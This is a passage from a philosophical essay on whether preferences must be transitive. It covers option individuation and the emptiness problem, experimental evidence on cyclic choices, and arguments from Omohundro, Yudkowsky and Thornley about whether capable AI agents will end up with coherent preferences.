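The philosopher Alex Worsnip, by contrast, thinks that coherence is a distinct part of rationality. On his account, attitudes are incoherent if, by their nature, anyone fully aware of having them all tends to give one up. Savage described something like this in his own case, where one of his preferences disappeared when he examined it. If Worsnip is right, the tendency to revise a cycle is part of what makes the cycle incoherent, as well as evidence that it is. People who understand their cycles and feel no pressure to revise them are then a serious difficulty, unless something else is suppressing the tendency.

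Worsnip also thinks that coherence gives us reasons, but they are reasons to deliberate in a certain way. On this view, Mr. S. should not treat keeping all three preferences as an option when he thinks about the jobs, but coherence doesn't give him a reason to drop any particular one. If this doesn't convince him, the money pump may still be useful to him as a practical warning, because he can want to keep his $20 even if he sees no point in being consistent.

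## Whether transitivity says anything until options are described

We can't tell whether someone's preferences form a cycle until we know how to describe the options. In Broome's example, Maurice can stay at home (H), visit Rome (R) or go mountaineering (M). Given a choice between home and Rome, he stays at home. He chooses Rome over mountaineering and isn't ashamed of it, because visiting Rome makes him look cultured. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could climb. So H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H.

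Maurice can reply that he was comparing four options, not three. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome (Hᵣ) is merely restful, but staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering (Hₘ) is also cowardly. His preferences are then Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, which is transitive.

This seems to describe Maurice better, and it also lets us predict what he would choose from all three options. With the mountain available, staying at home would be cowardly, so he would go to Rome. If home were a single option throughout, this choice would violate Sen's property α, since he refuses Rome when home is the only alternative. But unlike Mr. S., he can explain why adding the mountain changes how he compares the other two.

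If we never split options, we will call many reasonable people irrational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example of Sen's in which a friend offers you a choice of two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle only if taking the big apple is the same option whether or not it is greedy.

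### If every difference counts

The trouble is that anyone can use Maurice's defence. Suppose we describe each of Mr. S.'s jobs by the job he could have had instead:

| Offer | What he takes | What he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A when he could have had B | B when he could have had A |
| B or C | B when he could have had C | C when he could have had B |
| A or C | C when he could have had A | A when he could have had C |

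There are now six options, and each appears in only one row. A cycle needs comparisons that share options, so these comparisons cannot form one. We can even give him a utility function that assigns 1 to everything he takes and 0 to everything he refuses. The same method works for any number of options and for choices from larger menus, whatever the person chooses. Someone who picked a job by tossing a coin would satisfy transitivity. Sen's conditions α and β would no longer restrict anyone's choices either, because no option would ever appear on two menus.

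Broome calls this the emptiness problem. It also affects the money pump. Mr. S. could say that although he prefers A⁻ (the full professorship minus $20) to B, he prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A", and so refuse to pay in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson answers that if we may split options without limit, no series of choices will count as irrational.

This result also removes the counterexamples that critics of transitivity rely on. Baumann's Fred preferred pizza to saltimbocca because an extra $4 mattered to him and an extra $2 did not. He could say that saltimbocca is extravagant when he could have had pizza, but not when he could have had spaghetti. Saltimbocca would then count as two different meals, Fred would have a transitive ranking of four, and Baumann would no longer have a case of rational intransitivity.

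Transitivity still restricts Maurice's preferences. If Hᵣ ≻ R and R ≻ M, he must prefer Hᵣ to M. But he can never choose between these two, because staying at home is no longer Hᵣ once mountaineering is the alternative. If options can be split without limit, transitivity therefore restricts only comparisons that nobody can act on, and people's actual choices can follow any pattern.

### Rules for counting options

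We need a rule of individuation to avoid both extremes, one that decides when two descriptions count as the same option. Broome proposes that outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is reasonable to care about cowardice, Hᵣ and Hₘ are different options, and Maurice's preferences are transitive. If it isn't, staying at home is a single option, and his preferences are cyclic. Broome initially leaves open whether Maurice is rational.

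Broome's second remedy allows any amount of splitting but adds that rationality requires indifference between options whose differences do not justify a preference. It gives the same verdicts as the first. By transitivity, Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ implies Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ, so if Maurice ought to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, he has to give up one of his other preferences.

Gustafsson's rule is that we should treat outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He changed Broome's rule because of preferential gaps. Suppose, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, that someone must either care for his mother or fight for his country, and that the two are so unlike that rationality requires a gap. Neither preference would then be rational, so Broome's rule would absurdly count the two as the same outcome. Gustafsson's rule treats them as different, because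 a gap is not indifference. Gustafsson goes on to argue that rational people have no gaps, and if he is right, the two rules agree in practice. The advantage of his rule is that he can describe the options without assuming this conclusion.

One could object that such a rule makes identity intransitive, since it seems to count neighbouring cups of coffee as the same option but the first and last cups as different. Gustafsson answered this objection by pointing out that the drinker can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly.

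The rule also restores some money pumps that splitting would make impossible. Suppose Maurice also prefers M to Hᵣ. Even his finely described preferences now form the cycle Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hᵣ. An exploiter could not offer him a choice between M and Hᵣ, for the reason given above. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative was. So Hᵣ is the same option as staying at home without being a coward, and someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps because he has just come back from a harder climb and has nothing to prove. The exploiter can then make the offers.

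### Who decides what matters

Each of these rules needs a judgement about what people may care about, and that judgement largely determines how the rule applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports how Broome would deal with the woman who compared three cars by speed, safety and beauty in turn. Either the comparison affects how she sees a car, in which case the car's description should include this, or it makes no difference to the car. He thinks her preferences should be transitive either way. In the first case she has done nothing wrong, but in the second she must change one of her preferences. We can't tell which case applies without deciding whether "being the prettier of two cars" is worth caring about in addition to being pretty.

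Gustafsson's own verdicts show how fine these judgements can be. In one of his examples, a mother has one treat for two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Expected utility theory seems to forbid this, since a lottery between two equally good outcomes should be as good as each of them. Gustafsson defends her by distinguishing the outcome in which a child gets the treat fairly from the one in which the child gets it unfairly. He allows her to care about fairness and Maurice to care about cowardice, but does not allow Mr. S. to care, for its own sake, about keeping to a plan or about not being money-pumped.

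Gustafsson calls the lost opportunity a sunk cost. This is plausible at the end of the standard money pump, when the free full professorship is already gone. It is less obvious in the Upfront Money Pump, where Mr. S. still holds the contract when the department head asks for $20. Gustafsson replies that Mr. S. can foresee that he won't keep A for free whatever he does now, so he should regard it as already lost. Mr. S. might answer that he minds being the sort of person who pays for what he already holds, just as Maurice minds being the sort of person who stays at home. He could grant that minding this may be foolish, but ask why it is less rational than minding cowardice. Gustafsson's answer about sunk costs is a claim about what is worth caring about, and it does not follow from the structure of Mr. S.'s preferences.

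### Can the axiom remain purely formal?

In 1993 Broome used the emptiness problem to argue that a view he called moderate Humeanism is unstable. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's own finger. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational in itself (unless it rests on a false belief), but they hold that preferences must be consistent with one another. Broome argued that a Humean who accepts either of his remedies admits that some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as a preference between two ways of staying at home that don't differ in any way that matters, and so she stops being a Humean. If she rejects both remedies, she can't criticise any pattern of choices, and her Humeanism becomes extreme.

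Mamou thinks the Humean can avoid this problem. He argues that decision theory assumes the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the person deciding, and does not settle whether that description is legitimate. Savage, for example, required his descriptions of the world to leave out nothing relevant. On this view, we should split "staying at home" into separate options if Maurice cares about the difference. Whether he cares is a fact about him, so we needn't decide whether he ought to. Mamou concludes that decision theory needs a further theory of how to represent options, and that a Humean can accept one.

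This gives transitivity content, because we can't attribute to people whatever concerns would make them rational. Mr. S., for example, has given no sign of caring which job he turned down. But it is hard to find out what someone cares about without inferring it from the choices we are trying to assess. The philosopher James Dreier suggested asking Maurice about the comparison he can never act on. If he prefers staying home when the alternative is Rome to staying home when the alternative is mountaineering, his choices make sense. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care what the alternatives were, he is irrational.

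Mamou objects with a variant, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But her country has an old rivalry with Italy, and being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would fail Dreier's test, since she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was. Yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. In her case we should split Rome into two options, which gives Rome (instead of the mountains) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome (instead of home). Dreier could widen his test to cover every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it unreasonable to require people to check so many impossible choices before they count as rational.

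That demand seems less excessive given that choices aren't the only evidence of preferences. If Maurice hopes that nobody will invite him climbing, and is relieved when no invitation comes, we have evidence, without asking him, that he prefers a quiet, blameless week at home to the mountain.

But a purely psychological rule makes transitivity easy to satisfy for anyone with unusual concerns. If Mr. S. sincerely hated holding an assistant professorship he could have exchanged for an associate one, and felt similarly about the other pairs, the Humean would have to accept that he doesn't violate transitivity, while Broome's rule might still imply that he does. The Humean therefore keeps the axiom free of value judgements but gets a weaker standard, which faults only people whose choices conflict with what they themselves care about.

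Defenders of transitivity can reasonably point out that applying logic also depends on interpretation. Consider the argument that banks lend money and the side of a river is a bank, so the side of a river lends money. Its form is valid, but it fails because "bank" changes its meaning. Someone accused of contradicting herself can always claim that a word meant one thing the first time and another the second. If we accepted every such claim, nothing anyone said could violate the law of non-contradiction. We conclude that applying the law requires us to interpret people, not that the law is empty or that it is about the meaning of "bank". Transitivity likewise applies only when "staying at home" refers to the same thing in both comparisons.

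The comparison supports the Humean's rule better than Broome's. We can find out what a speaker means by "bank" without deciding what she has reason to want, but under Broome's rule, whether two options are the same depends on which preferences are rational. The two rules may differ less than this suggests. If Davidson was right that we work out what people care about partly by assuming that their concerns make sense, then applying the Humean's rule also involves some judgement about what is worth caring about.

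Either way, the emptiness problem concerns how the axiom applies more than whether it is credible. Someone can think that preferences among properly described options should obviously be transitive, with no argument needed, and still admit that this alone is not enough to criticise anyone's preferences. To criticise Mr. S., they also need the premise that the full professorship is the same option whichever job he refuses. That premise is easy to accept, but the corresponding premise about Maurice's options is the whole dispute in his case.

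### Momentary states or whole histories

A related question is whether we have preferences about how things are at a moment or about how they go over time. The blogger nostalgebraist raised it in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose an agent cares only about which of three states she is in, and prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. If she can go round the cycle and come back to exactly where she started, it is unclear what she has lost, since she can't mind how often she has been round.

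A money pump requires us to include the agent's money in the states. One of the replies mentions someone who wants to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago. If each journey costs $1 and she starts with $10, she returns to Chicago with $7. This is a different and worse state, and she can't get back to the first one. nostalgebraist argues that an agent who could plan would see this coming, so the loss is due to her lack of foresight and not to the cycle. The Upfront Money Pump answers this well, because Mr. S. pays there as a result of planning. nostalgebraist also suggests, in a footnote, that the real trouble with cyclic preferences may be that they leave a planner with nothing to aim at, which is close to the argument from having to choose.

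Another reply holds that the objects of preference should be complete histories of the world, including the future. On this view, an agent who is content to keep travelling between the same cities just likes an unusual kind of history. She may rank a year of travel above a year in Chicago with more money, and a year in Chicago above a year in New York, without any cycle in her preferences. She pays for each journey, but she isn't being exploited, because she is paying for a history she prefers.

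Her preferences about which city to visit next look cyclic if we leave out the dates and mistake "I would now like to go to New York" for a ranking of the two cities. But if the options are complete histories, the emptiness problem returns in an extreme form. Whatever a person does, we can suppose that she ranks the resulting history above all the others, and a history that includes everything never occurs twice. nostalgebraist objects that the theory would then have almost no content, and that the money pump, which assumes that someone has the same preferences through a series of choices, would be a misunderstanding. Nor does anyone choose between complete histories. We work out which life we would prefer, if we can at all, from our preferences about the events in it.

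The defender of histories answered with an example about shirts. Someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 every Saturday and every Monday to swap. She is not a money pump, since she gets what she wants each day. But suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She has a ticket for a red shirt on that day. She swaps it for a yellow ticket, then for a green one, and then pays $1 to have the red one back. If all she cares about is her money and which colour she wears on which day, she has exchanged one history for another that is the same except that she is a dollar poorer. (With foresight she could avoid this particular series, but an exploiter could ask for the payment first.)

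So preferences about histories can be cyclic in a way that matters, provided that the person is indifferent to the trades themselves. The reply relies on this indifference as a safe assumption about human beings, while Gustafsson would make it a requirement of rationality. Choosing between states and histories still leaves us to choose between the Humean's rule and Broome's, because a history is only an option described in great detail, and we have to decide which details count.

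Fixing a date is often enough to tell a real cycle from a taste for variety. A further reply to nostalgebraist is to ask which state someone wants the world to be in at a particular future time. The traveller can visit all three cities in a week, but she can't be in all three at noon on Friday. If for that moment she prefers New York to Chicago, San Francisco to New York, and Chicago to San Francisco, her love of travel no longer explains the cycle. The test would misjudge people who care about how they arrive, such as someone who promised to be in Chicago, unless the description included the promise.

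We can also test her liking for the tour itself. Suppose she can take it in only one of three months, and she prefers May to June, June to July, and July to May. These preferences are about histories, and they form a cycle. She could end up paying for the May ticket she already had, and enjoying the tour would not make up for the loss, since she would have had the same tour without paying.

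## What people choose and what they accept on reflection

Cyclic choices don't refute transitivity as a norm. Savage wanted to correct cycles he noticed in his own preferences, and experiments can test whether other people do too. The results matter most to those who think transitivity needs no argument. The first difficulty is finding people whose preferences really are intransitive.

### Marriage partners and gambles

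In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May published an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen students (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each partner beats the next on two of the three criteria, so these students may have been counting wins, like someone comparing the twelve flats. If all 62 students had tossed a coin for each pair, about a quarter would also have chosen in a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. But coin tosses would produce both cycles equally often, and no student chose the opposite cycle.

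Tversky looked for cycles in choices between gambles, in an experiment he published in 1969. One set contained five gambles whose prizes fell as the chance of winning rose:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles seemed about equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize, which would lead them to choose A over B, B over C, and so on. The difference in chances between A and E is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose E over A. (Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute the same habit to the self-torturer.)

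Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices in a preliminary session suggested an intransitive pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over several weeks, and most showed the pattern he expected. Because he selected them this way, the results can show that some people choose intransitively, but not how common this is. In interviews afterwards, most participants said that people are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices had not been.

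### Intransitive preferences or changing ones

People often choose differently when they face the same choice repeatedly. Tversky therefore proposed defining preference by probability. Let P(A, B) be the probability that someone chooses A over B. His test, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, then P(A, C) is at least ½. Someone who usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A fails it.

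Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, pointed out that a person can fail this test without ever having intransitive preferences. Suppose a gambler's mood varies. On a third of occasions she ranks the gambles A, B, C from best to worst, on another third B, C, A, and on the rest C, A, B. She then chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her choices look cyclic because her ranking changes between occasions, but each ranking is transitive.

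A different test allows for such changes. Anyone with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So however often her ranking changes, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

The moody gambler's probabilities add up to exactly 2. If she chose A over B, B over C, and C over A 80% of the time each, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her choices. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note that with up to five options, some mixture of transitive rankings fits the probabilities whenever the sum is at most 2 for every cycle of three options.

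Regenwetter and colleagues used such models to reanalyse earlier data, including Tversky's, and ran a new experiment in which 18 people made repeated choices between similar gambles. They concluded that the data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences. Even May's one-sided result could have arisen this way. If every student's ranking varied like the gambler's and could change between choices, about 30% of them would choose in one cycle and 4% in the opposite one. But it would be surprising if so many students changed their minds about marriage that quickly.

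Passing the new test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive either. Suppose a person has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A half the time and the reverse cycle the other half. She chooses each option from each pair half the time, so she passes both tests, although her preferences are never transitive. Similarly, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) argue that a low number of cycles in choices among three options doesn't show that people have transitive preferences and only occasionally slip, because various random procedures also produce few cycles.

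The dispute is partly about which explanation to prefer. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a model to six replications of Tversky's experiment. In their model, people compare gambles one attribute at a time, and their preferences can be transitive or intransitive depending on how much weight they give to differences of various sizes. The model fitted most participants' choices well, and many participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. Changing rankings could produce the same violations, but would not by themselves explain their direction. But some attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment found few people with the pattern he found. A few people plausibly have stable cycles among such gambles, but the evidence that many do is weak.

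Many experiments also require participants to choose, even if they are indifferent or have a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent among three gambles and picks arbitrarily from each pair has a one-in-four chance of producing a cycle. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, avoided this problem by letting their 308 participants in the UK and Germany put off a choice at a small expected cost. The participants faced the same 15 sets of lotteries five times, without feedback. The number who violated transitivity fell steadily and was significantly lower in the last round than in the first. By the end, 57.5% chose as if from a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as at the beginning. Nobody had told them that consistency was good, so they were not just obeying an instructor. But they may have become consistent out of habit, not because they saw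 anything wrong with their earlier choices.

### Asking people about the axiom

Other experimenters have confronted people with their violations. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon reported giving 38 business executives choices designed to make them violate several principles of decision theory. He then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Most of those who had violated transitivity called it a mistake and corrected it.

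Slovic and Tversky got a different result in 1974 when they tested the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, then written arguments on both sides. Few changed their minds, and many continued to violate the principle. Humphrey and Kruse have since found similar persistence in experiments that meet modern standards. So people don't accept every axiom of expected utility theory as soon as someone explains it to them.

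Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested transitivity and five other axioms on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. First, they showed participants each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Participants could let the rule determine a choice for them or make that choice themselves. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Next, participants chose between actual lotteries, many of which had led people to violate the axioms in earlier studies. Finally, participants who had selected a rule and then violated it saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could give up the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could affect how much money they received.

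Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people the opposite of each axiom, to check whether they would accept any rule they were offered. The opposite of transitivity says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A. The table compares the results for transitivity, its opposite and independence.

| | Transitivity | Its opposite | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who selected the rule | 83% | 11% | 83% |
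| Conflicts between the rule and a selector's choices | 41 | 22 | 96 |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% | 16% |
| Left the conflict alone | 17% | 23% | 47% |
| Other changes | 12% | 27% | 3% |

Of the participants who selected transitivity, 43% went on to violate it. When they saw the conflict, they usually changed their choices and hardly ever gave up the rule instead. Across all six axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in only 47% of conflicts. These results support Savage's report about himself and are consistent with his reacting more strongly to a cycle than to Allais's gambles. But the transitivity figures come from only 41 conflicts.

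Participants also accepted a version of Sen's property α, which the argument from having to choose relies on. The rule was that someone who chooses a lottery from a set of three should also choose it when only one of the other two is available. Again, 83% selected the rule, and when participants' choices conflicted with it, they changed those choices to fit the rule in 78% of cases.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the experiment and concluded that participants regarded violations of transitivity and this version of α as mistakes. They found no such evidence for independence or the other three axioms. Their new experiment, with 451 people, tested only α, so their support for transitivity comes from the same 41 conflicts.

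### A less favourable retest

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the axioms look too attractive. Transitivity may seem more sensible when it appears alongside its opposite, and the lists of prizes and probabilities gave participants no reason to violate it. They therefore left out the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and showed which prizes the lotteries would pay in the same circumstances. One set of lotteries, based on an earlier test of regret theory, was:

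| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid large regrets might choose 2 over 1 to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14, 3 over 2 to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and 1 over 3 to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. In the earlier test, by Loomes and colleagues in 1991, 21% of 100 participants chose in this cycle when the prizes were half as large and in pounds. Choosing at random would produce this cycle one time in eight.

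In the main part of the retest, 68% of the 237 participants in Bonn let transitivity choose for them, compared with 83% in Ohio. In Bonn, 28% violated it at least once. At the end, participants could revise any of their decisions, including those that didn't conflict. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if, in the end, the participant selected the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she declined the axiom and kept violating it. They classified 73% of the clear cases as intentional.

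The 73% is a share of a small group, so it does not necessarily contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck. The published percentages imply that 30 participants violated transitivity intentionally and 11 by mistake, while the other violators fit neither description. So about one participant in eight violated transitivity intentionally, the lowest proportion for any of the four axioms in the retest.

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected the axiom at the start, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had initially selected transitivity, the share of clear violations of transitivity that were intentional fell to a little under half. The display of the lotteries seems to matter less. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries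 in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which doesn't show which prizes go together, and 83% of the clear violations were still intentional.

But "intentional" may be too strong a word. A participant could decline the axiom because she wanted to make her own choices, not because she thought it was false. If she then violated it and changed nothing at the end, even if only because she was tired, the violation counted as intentional. Herweg and colleagues reply that, across all four axioms, participants changed their decision about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases and only 3% of the mistakes. This suggests that some people reconsidered and rejected an axiom. But in the other 71% of intentional cases, participants had declined the axiom from the start, and their reasons are less clear.

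### Deferring to the experimenter

People may revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. This is a serious worry about MacCrimmon's interviews, since an executive who has just heard an expert explain her violation may be too embarrassed to defend it. Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced the pressure by telling participants that there were no right answers and by making it as easy to give up a rule as to change a choice. Their participants never resolved a conflict with the opposite of transitivity just by changing their choices to fit it. If they had deferred to any rule they saw, they would have treated transitivity and its opposite alike.

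This doesn't rule out a subtler kind of deference. Participants could easily guess which of the two rules a decision theorist would approve of. They had also selected transitivity before they saw the conflict, and may have wanted to appear consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the earlier selection as an advantage, because it means participants are taking their own advice instead of the experimenter's, but people can also feel bound by a choice they made too quickly.

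Just as many participants selected independence as transitivity under the same conditions, but they changed their choices to fit independence only about half as often. A general wish to please the experimenter would not explain that difference. Transitivity may be more compelling, or it may just be easier to understand. Bayle and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, suggesting that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

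If so, better understanding might lead people to accept independence too, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on independence, with 500 participants, gives this idea little support. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection (questions with tempting wrong answers) changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and gave up the axiom in 30%. So participants who seemed more reflective were, if anything, less inclined to side with the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not run this test for transitivity.

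### Agreeing with a slogan

People can easily agree that someone who prefers a blue circle to an orange one, and the orange one to a green one, should prefer the blue one to the green one. The circles have no features besides color, so nothing suggests that different considerations might decide different comparisons. Someone who accepts the rule in this form may be picturing the circles as points on a line, which raises the worry about borrowed obviousness again. She may also accept it only as a rule that usually works. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that if choosing takes effort, people might let a rule choose for them even though they think it has exceptions.

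The final stage of the experiment partly answers this worry, because participants saw how the rule applied to their own choices. But they were choosing between small money lotteries, where many people already think that only the prizes and their chances should matter, so they may find it easy to admit a mistake. Someone would find it harder to give up one of Mr. S.'s preferences among jobs, or a judgement about Rachels's pains, because she may be confident of each and know why she has it. The choices between marriage partners in May's experiment are closer to such cases, but May recorded only what the students chose and didn't test whether they would stand by it.

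A fairer test would start with people who choose in cycles among jobs or partners, check that they repeat those choices, and give them the best arguments on both sides before they decide whether to change them. If most wanted to remove the cycle, that would be much better evidence that transitivity is compelling than agreement about coloured circles. If many understood the arguments and kept their cycles, that would weaken both the defence from reflective equilibrium and Worsnip's account of incoherence.

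The experiments on acceptance also haven't asked people about the milder failures of transitivity, which involve ties. Nielsen and Rehbeck's rule covers only strict choices, and they say that their experiment can't identify indifference. A participant who selects the rule hasn't said whether the coffee drinker must be able to rank neighbouring cups, or whether two ties can add up to a strict preference. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that about half of the participants who chose consistently throughout were indifferent between at least two lotteries, so ties are not rare. Someone who wants to treat the full axiom as obvious needs people to agree about ties as well.

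## Whether capable artificial agents must have transitive preferences

People who notice a cycle in their own choices often want to remove it. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect capable machines to end up without cycles too, whether or not anyone convinces the machines that cycles are irrational. This prediction is easy to confuse with the claim that the machines' preferences ought to be transitive, or that designers should make them transitive.

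Each of these claims could be true without the others. An agent could violate a genuine norm indefinitely if nothing corrected it. Training could remove every cycle from an agent's preferences even if no norm required this. And if a system were safer with intransitive preferences, its designers might have good reason to leave them that way, even if they thought them irrational.

### The argument from waste

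In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture on his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. Competitors who noticed could exploit this, and Omohundro thinks this pushes agents towards consistency, much as natural selection does with animals. But competition removes only the faults that someone is currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that could rewrite itself would look for every weakness it might have and fix those that were worth the resources. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will behave more and more like maximisers of expected utility, whose preferences are transitive.

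Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) calls paying to go round a cycle a dominated strategy, because the agent could have had the same result for free by staying where it was. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* explains how such behaviour would disappear even if no one knew that cycles are irrational. Suppose an agent takes three $50 taxi rides and ends up where it started. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, would tend to eliminate the rides because they waste $150. A programmer who saw the bill might also fix the agent, or the agent might notice the waste and change itself.

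Arbital's conclusion is more cautious than Omohundro's. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent, so even an advanced one will have some inconsistencies. But if humans can predict a damaging inconsistency, the agent should be able to find and remove it too, so we should expect advanced agents to look consistent to us. Arbital allows that an inconsistency might remain if it does no damage and so isn't worth removing. A powerful system might also stay inconsistent if someone built it by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and prevented it from improving itself.

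### What the theorems establish

People who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no such theorems.

Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's implies that an agent who violates its axioms will lose anything. Dutch-book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The most promising candidate is the complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky took to be the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But this theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and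 transitive, so it can't be a reason to expect them to be.

Yudkowsky described his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. A reviewer of his essay complained that many critics know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and pointed them to the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem. The complaint may be fair in the debate about probabilities, but these two theorems don't help justify transitivity, because both assume it.

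The argument about AI must therefore rely on money pumps, and Thornley stresses that these need premises that could be false. The most important premise is completeness. Omohundro's derivation overlooks preferential gaps, so it treats an agent without cycles as if it had a complete and transitive ranking. Gustafsson's case for the full axiom includes an argument for completeness, but Thornley thinks an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

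Suppose the traveller has swapped her free Boston trip for Austin. Under the policy, she doesn't pay a dollar to swap back, and because of the gap in her preferences, refusing doesn't go against any of them. Gustafsson replies that she could later break such a policy without being irrational. That matters if we are asking whether her preferences are rational, but much less if we are predicting what a machine will do, because a program that always follows the policy never loses the dollar.

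Thornley also argues that, for an agent with foresight, the policy never conflicts with a preference. Suppose the agent can either take A now or go on to choose between B and C. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left the agent with C, which it likes less than B. But if strict preference is transitive, C is also worse than A. An agent with foresight would have taken A at once, so it would never reach the choice between B and C.

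The proof assumes that strict preference is transitive. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, then C is not worse than A, and the agent could end up in exactly this trouble. So the policy can protect agents with incomplete preferences, but that doesn't show that intransitive preferences are equally safe.

### Two pennies

In the comments on Thornley's argument, one reader described an agent that is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B, and pays another dollar for A. The exploiter then offers it C plus a dollar in exchange for A. The agent accepts, because the extra dollar makes it prefer the trade. It now has C again and is a dollar poorer. Thornley called this a nice point but replied that it doesn't cover an agent with a gap between A and C, which need not prefer C plus a dollar to A.

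So another reader designed a series of choices for that agent:

| Choice | If it chooses step by step | If it foresees the later offers |
|---|---|---|
| Take A or C for free | either | A |
| With C, pay a penny for B? | yes | would say yes |
| With B, pay a penny for A? | yes | would say yes |

If the agent considers each choice by itself, it may take C first, then pay a penny for B and another for A. It would then have spent two pennies to get A, which it could have had for free. If it picks at random whenever it has a gap, this will happen about half the time.

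Thornley replied that foresight prevents the loss. The agent knows that if it takes C, it will make both payments. Its first choice is therefore really between A and A minus two pennies, so it takes A.

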